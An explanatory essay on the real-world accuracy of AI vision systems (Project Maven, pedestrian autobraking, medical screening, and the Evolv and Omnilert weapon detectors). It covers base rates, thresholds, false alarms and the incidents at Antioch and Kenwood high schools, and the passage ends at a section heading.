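Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find objects in drone video, began with a successful demonstration. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, the Pentagon paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. The demonstration impressed the deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project.

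By the end of the year the software was running in Somalia, where the special operators found it useless and disconnected it. They later found an improved version somewhat useful, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

The early models had learned mostly from desert footage. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30% or lower when the military used them in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine in 2022, the models could not recognise tanks or pick out objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The scores began to recover after the military gathered satellite images of the Russian columns on the road to Kyiv and had its suppliers retrain the models. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*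 (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says some of this retraining happened overnight. New local images can therefore help models recover from a large drop in accuracy, but someone first has to notice the drop and collect the images.

An overall accuracy score can hide poor performance in particular conditions. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. People also see less in fog and snow, so a fair comparison would need the analysts' score in the same weather. Maven's accuracy may have changed since 2024.

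### Why the model's confidence is no safeguard

A model may report high confidence even when a change of scene makes it inaccurate, so a buyer can't rely on its confidence to select the cases a person should check. Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force general, described an example in 2021, which the news site Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program had worked well at finding a single surface-to-surface missile viewed at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor and had it look for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

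This was a spoken remark, and the Air Force published no details with it. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed at once, so nobody can tell from this account which change lowered the accuracy. But the combination of low accuracy and high confidence is easy to explain.

A model computes its confidence from the same features as its answer. If an outstretched arm raises the score for "gun", it also raises the confidence, whether or not there is a gun. Engineers can adjust the scores on test images until about 90% of the answers with 90% confidence are correct. This match holds for images like those in the test. In a new scene, the same features may appear with different objects, and the confidence can stay high even when the answer is wrong.

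Suppose a product makes 1,000 detections, each with about 90% confidence, and the buyer has people check only those below 80%. The buyer would expect around 100 errors. If accuracy has fallen to 25%, there are 750 errors, and the reviewers see none of them. Raising the confidence threshold might not help, because the wrong answers may score as high as the right ones.

Researchers have developed better warning signs of error. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses statistics on how the training images in each category vary. It caught errors better than rival methods on ImageNetV2 and on artificially corrupted photographs. The test images that differed most from the training images, a set of naturally occurring hard photographs, showed the limits of methods that depend on training data. Buyers would most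 need a warning when the difference is this large.

### Automatic braking at night

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation that tests cars, found that systems that automatically brake for pedestrians reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but have a negligible effect on dark roads, according to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025). The overall figure is a weighted average like the one above. If 40% of the crashes would have happened in the dark, the systems must have prevented about 45% of the others (0.27 ÷ 0.6). Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night, so the average overstates how many deaths the systems prevent.

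When IIHS introduced a night-time test of pedestrian automatic braking in 2022, only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, and more than half earned a basic score or no credit (IIHS, *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, 2022).

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) varied the street lighting and the pedestrian's clothes. They tested three 2023 vehicle models with a dummy that wore black, white, black with reflective strips, or a highly reflective jacket, according to Autobody News' *Pedestrian Safety Gear Fails to Aid Automated Crash Prevention*. Two of the three systems could not detect people in reflective clothing, Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows That Two Auto Braking Systems Can't See People* (2025) reports. Road workers wear reflective strips because they help human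 drivers see them. The systems may have failed because bright bands on a dark body look unlike most pedestrians in the training data, but the result alone doesn't establish this.

Automatic braking can be made to work better in the dark. In tests by the American motoring organisation AAA, systems avoided none of the night-time collisions in 2019 and 60% in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. High-visibility clothing helped some cars in AAA's tests avoid the pedestrian more often, but it caused one system to stop detecting the pedestrian completely. A fleet buyer whose staff work on roads at night would therefore need the result for the particular model of car. It is too early to assume that the improvement on the test track has reduced crashes on the road, because the finding of a negligible effect in the dark comes from earlier cars.

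### When medical imaging held up

Medicine has some of the best evidence on both sides, because doctors can often find out later who was ill. Google's software for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, had performed well on stored images before nurses in Thailand began using it. Beede and colleagues visited 11 clinics for their 2020 paper *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. In the first six months, the software rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) because their quality was too low. Only two of the clinics had a room that staff could darken for good eye photographs.

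Rejecting an image is safer than giving a confident wrong answer, but it can lead to an unnecessary trip to a specialist. A detection rate that covered only the images the software accepted would also leave out these rejections.

Later results from Thailand were much better. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The software detected 91.4% of the cases that threatened sight, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who reviewed the images, and both had false alarm rates a little under 5%. The software stayed accurate in ordinary clinics, although the earlier study shows that the clinics needed more than accuracy.

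#### A threshold that needed resetting

Google's breast-screening software had more mixed results when it moved from past images to live ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* first tested it on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, with 39 months of follow-up to find missed cancers. The software detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and its false alarm rate was 5.7%, compared with 4.8%. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites in shadow mode, meaning that its results did not affect patients' care. They found a distribution shift, a difference between the live data and the earlier data, and concluded that the software's threshold needed resetting.

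If one hospital's equipment raised every score by 0.05, a threshold of 0.60 would flag cases that would have scored only 0.55 elsewhere, and more healthy women would be called back for tests. Raising the threshold to 0.65 would restore the original performance exactly. Resetting the threshold works only if the shift leaves the cases ranked in the same order. If cancers at the new hospital start to score lower than healthy tissue, no threshold can correct that.

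#### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence that a vision product can help in ordinary use comes from a Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). It randomly assigned women in the national screening programme to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with the help of software called Transpara. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that Transpara sent high-risk mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one, and also gave the radiologists advice.

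*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in an early analysis of 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that in a later analysis the figures were 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, and the radiologists had 44% less reading to do with the software.

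Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, but most of the additional ones found with the software were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This suggests that the software was finding cancers worth treating early. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were 12% less common in the software group. That difference could be due to chance, but it makes it less likely that the lighter workload led to more missed cancers.

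MASAI measured the combined performance of radiologists and Transpara, so it does not show that Transpara would have done as well alone, or that its accuracy was the same as on stored images. The combined result is arguably more useful to a hospital that intends to use the software in the same way.

#### What the successes had in common

The successful medical deployments had several advantages over a camera at a school entrance. Staff position each patient at a purpose-built machine, so lighting, distance and angle vary far less than in a corridor, and they can often retake a poor picture. In MASAI, a radiologist also read every mammogram, so the software alone could not rule out a cancer. The programmes could also check their results against biopsies and later diagnoses, and so detect a shift that would not show in the software's own scores.

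Some of the apparent advantage may come from selection. Hospitals are more likely to run a large trial of a product that has already done well in smaller studies, and a product that fails early may never appear in a paper. MASAI also tested only one version of Transpara, in one country. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version, 1.7, with the newer 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For cancers that appeared between screening rounds, the two versions were nearly equal, at 44.5% and 45.0%. A clear improvement on one group of cases may therefore not extend to the cases that people miss.

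A school can copy some of the conditions that helped in medicine, for example by lighting an entrance evenly and mounting the camera where people have to walk towards it, but it can't rely on an armed visitor to stand still for a second picture.

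## Why rare targets produce mostly false alarms

Most of a gun-detection product's alerts can be false, even at a well-lit entrance where it performs as well as it did in the vendor's test. Almost nobody who walks in has a gun, so a small false alarm rate among unarmed people can produce far more alerts than the few guns do.

### How to calculate precision

Precision depends on the detection rate (d), the false alarm rate (f) and the base rate (b), which is how common real targets are among everything the product examines. If N people walk in, bN of them are armed and the product flags d × bN of those. It also flags f × (1 − b)N of the unarmed people. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts gives a formula in which N cancels out:

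precision = db / (db + f(1 − b))

Suppose a product has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. In a demonstration, someone walks past it ten times with a gun and ten times without one. On average this gives 9.5 correct alerts and 0.1 false ones, so about 99% of alerts are correct.

The buyer then installs the same product at a school where 1,000 students enter once a day for 180 days. If two of these 180,000 passes involve a gun, the product will probably detect both, but it will also flag 1% of the other 179,998, or about 1,800. Precision is about 0.1%, and staff would deal with ten false alarms a day.

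With the same two rates, precision depends entirely on the base rate:

| Setting | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 in 2 | 99% |
| A condition as common as cancer in breast screening | 6 in 1,000 | 36% |
| Guns found by Evolv's customers | 1 in 8,000 | 1.2% |
| School example | 1 in 90,000 | 0.1% |

The third base rate comes from Evolv's *4 Billion People. Incredibly Proud, Very Thankful… More Work to Do*, a March 2026 blog post. One of the company's founders wrote that its walk-through scanners screen about 4 million people a day and that customers report finding about 500 guns, many of them legally carried. The true base rate must be somewhat higher, because customers can't report the guns they miss. The figure also combines stadiums and hospitals with schools, so it may be far from the rate at any one site.

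The base rate also depends on what the buyer counts as a target. Evolv (2026) reports that its customers have found more than 1.7 million weapons of all kinds since 2021. With about 4 billion people screened, that is roughly one weapon per 2,400 people. Counting knives as well as guns raises the base rate, which makes precision look better.

A short demonstration is a poor test of the false alarm rate. A product that wrongly flags 1% of unarmed people has a 90% chance of raising no false alarms in ten unarmed passes (0.99¹⁰), and one that wrongly flags 5% has a 60% chance. The buyer would probably see no false alarms from either product, but over the school year the first would raise 1,800 and the second 9,000.

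An accuracy target can be just as misleading. TechSpot reports that Hempfield Area High School hoped its Wi-Fi weapons sensor would reach 95% accuracy, which could have made it the school's main security system. "It's not near 95%," the superintendent said. Even 95% accuracy would mean a false alarm rate of about 5% when nearly everyone is unarmed, or 50 false alarms a day in the example school.

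In practice, false alarms are also less evenly spread than the formula implies. If a student's binder sets off the alarm on Monday, it will probably do so again on Tuesday. Staff may then start waving that student through, even on a day when the bag contains something dangerous.

#### Cameras examine far more than people

Camera software examines video all day, while a walk-through scanner examines each person once. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Baltimore County's schools connected Omnilert's gun detection software to more than 7,000 cameras. If that software judged every ten-second clip from 7,000 cameras over an eight-hour day, it would judge about 20 million clips. A false alarm rate of 1% would produce about 200,000 false alarms a day, and even one false alarm per 100,000 clips would produce about 200.

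A buyer can't compare a camera vendor's percentage with a scanner vendor's without knowing what each counted. False alarms per camera per day is a more useful figure, because the buyer can multiply it by the number of cameras to estimate the daily total. False alarms can also outnumber correct ones in live face recognition, since very few passers-by are on a police watchlist.

### What moving the threshold does

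A buyer with too many false alarms can raise the threshold, but the product will then miss more guns. How many more depends on how much the scores of armed and unarmed people overlap. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, and one threshold gives the 95% and 1% used above, other thresholds would give these results at the school:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | False alarms a year | Precision |
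|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 9,000 | 0.02% |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 1,800 | 0.1% |
| High | 81% | 0.1% | 180 | 0.9% |
| Very high | 60% | 0.01% | 18 | 6% |

Even at the highest threshold, about 15 of every 16 alerts are false, and the product misses four in ten guns. To reduce both false alerts and missed guns, the school would need a model that better distinguishes guns from other objects, or a second check on each alert.

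The vendor of this product could truthfully advertise that it detects 99% of guns and that it wrongly flags only one unarmed person in 10,000, although no single threshold gives both results. The first figure comes from the low threshold and the second from the very high one. The vendor may not intend to mislead anyone. A laboratory may choose a sensitive setting to learn what the product can detect, while a stadium chooses a less sensitive one to avoid queues, and the marketing department then uses the best figure from each.

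#### Evolv's sensitivity settings

Evolv's scanner, for example, has settings from A to G, according to IPVM's *Why We Believe Evolv Express Is Not Actually Intelligent*. At the lower settings, IPVM says, the scanner misses smaller knives but still alarms on many laptops. At the higher settings, it finds more knives but starts to alarm on phones.

In January 2024 an Evolv sales manager described using "a B setting" around the Super Bowl to stop people bringing in a bomb or an AR-15 rifle, while accepting that somebody might have a .38 calibre pistol. IPVM's *NFL Distances Itself From Evolv* reports that the National Football League denied Evolv had ever provided game-day perimeter security at a Super Bowl. The manager's account is therefore poor evidence of where Evolv has worked, but it shows how the company explained the setting to customers.

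After a 2022 stabbing at a school in Utica, officials raised its Evolv scanners' sensitivity. The false alarm rate doubled to 50%, according to FTC allegations reported in KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. In 2023, Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to find more knives, but warned that the scanner would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that schools might need more staff, according to the FTC.

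Evolv responded to the FTC case by saying that the agency had challenged its past marketing, not the "core efficacy" of its products, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*. In an open letter about IPVM's coverage, Evolv (2024) also argued that nearly all mainstream security equipment, including metal detectors, has sensitivity settings, and that choosing a setting to find certain weapons is not the same as missing weapons.

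Evolv's point about metal detectors is correct. IPVM's *How Metal Detectors Can Perform Like Evolv At 90% Lower Price* acknowledges that an ordinary metal detector can also miss small weapons if staff tune it to ignore phones and keys. Evolv's second argument is weaker, because if a venue bans all guns, a pistol that gets past a scanner set to find rifles is still a miss. IPVM accepts that a vendor can reasonably offer such a setting, so the two sides disagree mainly about how openly the vendor should describe the trade-off.

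Evolv has not always made the trade-off clear. When it announced the NCS4 stadium test, it advertised "an unmatched combination of high-performance weapons detection, low false alarm rates" and speed. But that test left out laptops and umbrellas, so it could not have shown how many false alarms they would cause at the high sensitivity setting used in the knife test.

A brochure from Evolv (July 2026) has a similar weakness. According to a footnote, its claims rest on tests of detection and false alarms "across sensitivity settings", so the best results for each may have come from different settings. Evolv's case study *Lincoln Center for the Performing Arts Trailblazes Next-generation Security Screening* (2022) advertises a 70% reduction in false positives, which a venue could achieve simply by making its equipment less sensitive. A buyer needs the detection and false alarm rates from the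 same test, at the setting they intend to use.

### What scanners flagged in New York

In the summer of 2024, New York's police tried Evolv's scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days. In 2,749 scans, they found 12 knives and no guns, and recorded 118 false positives (City & State, 2024).

The police gave the false positive rate as 4.29%, dividing the 118 false alarms by all 2,749 scans. An article published by Roosevelt House, a policy institute at Hunter College, gave a rate of 90% by dividing the 118 by the 130 alerts. Both calculations are correct, but the first is close to the false alarm rate and the second is the share of alerts that were wrong. Precision was therefore about 9% if knives count as targets, and zero if only guns do. CBS News reports that Mayor Eric Adams had predicted that every turnstile would eventually be able to identify someone carrying a gun. At the pilot's false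 alarm rate, such turnstiles would produce about 43,000 false alarms per million riders.

The pilot found no guns, but that is weak evidence for the Legal Aid Society's claim that it was "objectively a failure". If one rider in 8,000 carried a gun, the same rate as among the people Evolv's customers screen, there was only about a 30% chance that any of the 2,749 scans included one, so even a perfect scanner would probably have found none. The 118 false alarms for 12 knives are a better reason to doubt the scanners.

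The police also did not say how long each screening took, how many officers it required or how many riders refused, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. The refusals could matter a lot because a rider with a gun has the strongest reason to refuse. Evolv did not respond to inquiries for the article.

#### Observations at museums and a stadium

The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York group that campaigns and brings lawsuits against surveillance, worked with IPVM to observe Evolv's scanners in ordinary use at three museums, a performing arts venue, a sports stadium and a bowling alley. S.T.O.P.'s *Stand By Me* reports that the scanners flagged one in four visitors, and up to 54% on rainy days, although none of the visitors had a weapon.

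The observers could not be certain that nobody was armed. They reported that operators often ignored the alarms or made only a cursory check, so a knife at the bottom of a bag could have gone unnoticed. But this hardly affects the false alarm rate, because even if one visitor in 2,400 had a weapon, almost all flagged visitors would still have been unarmed.

The rainy-day figure probably reflects umbrellas, which contain metal. In a press release, S.T.O.P.'s research director said that the scanners are "better at flagging umbrellas than weapons" (S.T.O.P., 2024). The observations can't support that comparison, because the observers did not send any known weapons through the scanners. S.T.O.P. says it asked Evolv and the venues for comment, and that the venues declined or did not reply. It mentions no answer from Evolv.

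S.T.O.P. and IPVM both had reasons to look for bad results, but records from a Bronx hospital show a similar alert rate. Over seven months, about 50,000 of 194,000 scans there (26%) set off an alarm, and 85% of those alarms were false, according to a TipRanks summary of reporting by The Verge and Hell Gate. The Utica school's false alarm rate was about 25% before officials raised the sensitivity. The subway's 4% may be lower because the police used a less sensitive setting or scanned people with fewer bags.

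Police officers set off most of the hospital's correct alarms, which raised its precision to 15%, high for a place where few people should be armed. Without them, precision would have been below about 8%. If armed officers often walk through a site's scanner, the site can report higher precision without finding any more of the weapons its staff are worried about.

These counts are from 2024 or earlier, and Evolv may have improved its scanners since. The newer figures on its home page, *Creating Safer Experiences for Millions Worldwide*, are the numbers of people screened and firearms detected, which don't show whether the false alarm rate has fallen. The page also says that customers can see their own alert rates in an online portal, so a buyer could ask several current customers for their rates and the settings they use.

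### Why field counts cannot reveal misses

None of these counts can give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many weapons the scanners missed. Suppose Evolv's customers find 500 guns a day. Their records would be the same whether the scanners detected 95% of guns and missed about 26 out of 526, or detected 50% and missed 500 out of 1,000.

Searching a random sample of people who set off no alarm would rarely find a gun that the scanner missed. If one person in 8,000 has a gun and the scanner misses 5% of guns, staff would have to search about 160,000 people to find one missed gun.

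People therefore tend to discover misses by accident or through violence. Gizmodo reports that the FTC alleged scanners had missed an off-duty police officer's gun but set off an alarm for a student's lunchbox. NBC Chicago lists stabbings at schools with Evolv scanners in Utica and Buffalo, New York, and in Columbus, Ohio. But a stabbing inside a school does not prove that the scanner missed the knife, which may have come in through a window or another door. In its open letter, Evolv complained that IPVM had blamed its scanners for weapons that never went through them.

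If staff at the Bronx hospital had recorded every time an armed police officer walked through, including the times when no alarm sounded, they could have calculated a detection rate for police pistols. They would still have needed a seeded trial to find the rate for knives or smaller guns.

A fall in the number of weapons found is also hard to interpret. Utah's Granite School District told KSL that its scanners had been an "effective deterrent" and that fewer weapons had come onto campus since it installed them. If the district based this on the number of weapons its staff found, that number could have fallen because students left their weapons at home or because they learned which ones the scanners miss.

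### When false alarms are worth accepting

Many buyers would accept a lot of false alarms to avoid missing one gun. "This is about saving kids," a school system's director of safety said in Hunterbrook Media's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*. Hunterbrook's investment fund held Evolv shares at the time, so it had an interest in good news about the company, but the argument is still worth answering.

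A product with low precision can still be worth using. At the example school, staff would check about 950 people for each gun they found. If each unnecessary check costs $5 in staff time and delay, that is about $4,700 per gun. Most guns that students bring to school are probably never fired there, but suppose that one in 500 would otherwise lead to a shooting, and that the school would pay $20 million to prevent it. Finding a gun is then worth $40,000 on average, far more than the checks cost.

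The argument is much weaker as a reason to keep lowering the threshold, because each step finds fewer additional guns and causes more additional false alarms. These figures follow from the earlier table of thresholds:

| Change in threshold | Extra false alarms per extra gun found | Cost per extra gun at $5 a check | Cost per extra gun at $50 a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high to high | 390 | $1,900 | $19,000 |
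| High to medium | 5,800 | $29,000 | $290,000 |
| Medium to low | 90,000 | $450,000 | $4.5 million |

If finding a gun is worth $40,000, the school should choose the medium threshold when a check costs $5 and the high one when it costs $50. Someone who thinks a shooting is ten times as likely, or ten times as bad, would value finding a gun at $400,000, but at $5 a check they should still stop at the medium threshold. The dollar values are invented. A school makes this trade-off whenever it chooses a threshold, though some people will object to putting a price on children's lives at all. Money spent on checking bags can't pay for counsellors or better locks.

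The cost of a false alarm depends mostly on what happens next. A glance into a bag takes little time, but some responses are far more serious. Matthews reports that in November 2026 four teenagers in Baltimore County sued Omnilert, school officials and police officers, alleging that police had held them at gunpoint and handcuffed them after a false gun alert over a bag of Doritos. If only one false alarm in 1,000 led to harm and legal costs of $100,000, the average cost of a false alarm would rise by $100. The example school should then choose the very high threshold.

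Staffing ordinary checks is also expensive. Granite School District pays $280,000 for a four-year lease of its detectors and $250,000 a year for the security staff who run them, according to KSL. Each year, the staff cost more than three times as much as the equipment.

False alarms can also cause misses if staff stop taking alerts seriously, as S.T.O.P. and IPVM observed in New York. If staff properly checked only half of the alerts at the low threshold, with its 50 false alarms a day, they would find about half of the guns, although the product detects 99%. At the high threshold, with about one false alarm a day, they would find 81% if they checked every alert.

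## From camera coverage to human response

Those percentages hold only if every gun comes within the product's reach. This is nearly true of a walk-through scanner at a school's only open entrance. But gun detection software can find a gun only when it is out in the open and in view of a camera the software monitors. Staff must then recognise the alert as real and act in time to help. A demonstration usually tests only whether the model flags a gun that someone holds up to a camera.

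For a single incident, the chance of a useful response is the product of four chances:

useful response = c × v × d × r

- c is the chance that the gun comes into a monitored camera's view.
- v is the chance that it is visible there, and not under a coat.
- d is the chance that the model flags a visible gun.
- r is the chance that staff act correctly and in time after an alert.

Each chance is conditional on the ones before it, so v applies only to guns in a monitored view, and d only to guns that are visible there. With invented values of 0.25, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 for c, v, d and r, the result is about 12%. When a presenter holds a gun in plain sight of a monitored camera, c and v are both 1. If a colleague is waiting for the alert, r is also close to 1, and the audience sees the product work about 90% of the time.

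The same invented values show where a school would gain most from an improvement:

| Change | Chance of a useful response |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| The model flags every visible gun | 13.5% |
| Staff respond perfectly to every alert | 13.5% |
| Monitored cameras cover half of the likely places, not a quarter | 24% |
| Monitored cameras cover all of them | 49% |

A perfect model raises the result by little more than one percentage point, while doubling the coverage doubles it. More cameras also produce more false alarms, which could lower r if staff can't keep up.

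The value of d has to come from guns as they would appear at the site, not from clear, close views.

### The shooting at Antioch High School

On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed a 16-year-old student, injured two others and then killed himself. The school district had spent about $1 million on Omnilert's gun detection software and had deployed it at all its schools the previous February, but the software raised no alert before the shots.

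The district and the company explain this differently. District officials said the shooter was too far from the cameras, Musa reports in CNN's *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told CNN that the gun was not visible. In a later statement to WPLN News, the company said the district had chosen to run the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras. Only one of these was in the cafeteria, and it pointed at another part of the room. Omnilert added that, as far as it knew, the shooter had kept the gun hidden until the shooting.

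The explanations call for different remedies. If distance was the problem, a closer camera might have let the model detect the gun. If the camera faced the wrong way, the district needed to monitor more of the room. If the shooter hid the gun until he fired, no camera could have given a warning, though the police could still have used an alert to locate him. In each case the model never had a usable picture of the gun, so the shooting is very little evidence of its detection rate.

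"A quarter of the cameras" is also a poor estimate of c. The cafeteria had a monitored camera, so a list of monitored rooms would have included it. The buyer needs to know which parts of each room the software can see, and whether a gun there would appear large enough in the picture to be detected.

After the shooting, the software flagged guns that police officers had drawn, including on the cafeteria camera. Omnilert says this shows that the system was "fully functional". These detections make a disconnected camera or a broken model an unlikely explanation. But Omnilert did not say how many officers' guns the software missed, and officers searching a building probably hold their guns in view for much longer than the shooter did.

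In May 2026, Antonyous Henin, a student shot in the arm, sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system. The complaint alleges that Omnilert knew or should have known about "significant operational limitations", according to *School shooting survivor sues AI gun detection firm failed to spot weapon*. Matthews reports that these limitations concern camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon, and that the complaint accuses Omnilert of failing to disclose them adequately. No court has established that these allegations are true.

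Omnilert's defence and Henin's claim could both be partly right. The district may have chosen the cameras, as Omnilert says, but not understood how much protection it was giving up. The case may depend on what the company told the district before it chose. Since the shooting, the district has put Omnilert on more cameras and added Evolv's scanners, which can find some concealed weapons, to its middle and high schools.

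#### How much warning a camera can give

Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told CNN that software like Omnilert's has "zero chance of actually preventing a school shooting". His main reason is that many shooters hide the gun in a bag or jacket until just before they use it. In the formula, v may be high by the end of an attack but low when a warning would help most.

Omnilert says that its software detects a visible gun in under a second and that an emergency response begins within 20 seconds in most cases. If a shooter draws a gun five seconds before firing, even this response would usually begin after the first shot. The response could still help staff lock doors and tell police which room to enter.

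"Zero chance" is too strong, though, because some attackers walk in from outside with a gun in hand, and a camera at the edge of the car park might then give a minute's notice. The district says Omnilert would have raised an alert in the 2023 shooting at the Covenant School, also in Nashville, because the attacker approached this way. That is plausible, but nobody can test it now. Marlow and Marc Zimmerman, who studies firearm injuries at the University of Michigan, both told CNN that no data show that gun detection software prevents school shootings.

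A buyer therefore has to decide what counts as a useful response before estimating r. If the response has to stop the first shot, r may be close to zero for a gun drawn at the last moment. The same software and staff could achieve a much higher r if the goal is to help police find the shooter.

### The false alert at Kenwood High School

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, the response went wrong although trained staff had read the alert correctly. On the evening of October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting outside the school with three friends after football practice, eating Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

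| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

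Allen told a local television station that officers made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him, according to ABC7's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025). A lawsuit the four students later filed describes at least six police cars and eight officers, several with guns drawn, who handcuffed and searched all four, according to Simpson's *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (2026). The officers found no weapons, and one of them remarked, "It's the Omnilert."

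Under the district's procedure, only its trained safety staff decide whether to call the police. Principals and other staff receive the same alerts "for awareness purposes". The principal did not know that the safety staff had cancelled this alert.

#### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and reported in November 2025. According to the Baltimore Banner's detailed account, it found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near hip or pocket level and held an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. The chip bag alone had not triggered the alert. An Omnilert spokesperson had earlier pointed to the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image.

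Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the picture. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the message that the alert had been cancelled. The principal reported noticing the message only after trying to reach safety staff and speaking to police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

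The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but it could not produce attendance logs, so the investigators could not confirm it. They recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners that month.

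The inspector general also concluded that the software "did not show any bias", because it looks at objects and does not consider race or gender. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that bias played a part. Davis doubts that the principal would have reported a group of white students. The inspector general's reasoning does not fully answer either concern. Software that never records race can still make more mistakes about dark-skinned people, for instance if their hands contrast less with a dark object. Checking this would require comparing false alert rates between groups. No test of the software could show how the principal would have treated white students.

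#### What the alert counts mean

Staff in Baltimore County received thousands of alerts between November 2023 and November 2025, and fewer than 1% required notifying the police. According to Matthews, the inspector general found that Omnilert's own monitoring had already removed 96% of the objects the software first flagged, before alerts reached staff. If both figures cover the same alerts, then of every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 reached staff and fewer than four required notifying the police.

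The students' lawsuit alleges that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives. This is a stronger claim than the inspector general made, because an alert can be correct or reasonable without requiring police. Matthews notes that some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The true precision could therefore be higher than 1%, but based on the counts, the great majority of alerts were almost certainly not emergencies.

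The counts also show how much the workload differs at each stage. If "thousands" means 3,000, the county's safety staff handled about four alerts a day, while each of its 165 schools averaged about nine a year. Omnilert's monitoring would have dealt with about 100 flagged objects a day. A principal could easily forget the procedure between alerts, and someone at the county office could easily become too used to them.

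Other buyers may struggle to get comparable figures. Maryland ordered a study of weapon detection in its 24 school systems, with a final report due by December 1, 2026. But the law behind the study keeps the collected information out of the public record, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025).

#### Model error, procedural error and allegation

The four students sued on November 17, 2026. Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, a page by the group representing them, says the defendants are Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual school and police officials. The students want damages and a court order barring the county from using Omnilert or similar systems until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. Several of their claims overlap with the official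 findings, but others remain allegations:

| Stage | Official account or finding | Allegation in the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It flagged a harmless object because of the hand's movement, position and angle | It gave a 90% probability that a gun was present |
| Omnilert's monitoring staff | They forwarded the alert | They missed an error, and Omnilert was negligent |
| County safety staff | They cancelled the alert within two minutes | Gaps in communicating the cancellation let the police response go ahead |
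| Principal | The principal reported the alert without knowing of the cancellation | The principal sent a screenshot without checking whether the alert was still active |
| Police | They responded to a report of a person with a weapon | They stopped and searched the students unlawfully |

The model wrongly flagged something that was not a gun. The armed response also required a procedural error, because the people responsible for reviewing the alert had already recognized it as a false alarm. Both the district and Omnilert have said that the system worked as intended by sending a possible threat to people for review. That is a fair description of the first two minutes, but it leaves out the text messages, which were also part of the system and which, according to the inspector general, made the cancellation easy to miss.

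A more accurate model would have produced fewer false alerts for staff to mishandle. If staff mishandle one false alert in 1,000, 3,000 false alerts will lead to about three unnecessary police responses. Halving either the number of false alerts or the rate of mishandling would halve the number of unnecessary responses. For a buyer, changing who can summon the police is probably quicker and cheaper than waiting for a better model.

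### Why people miss rare targets

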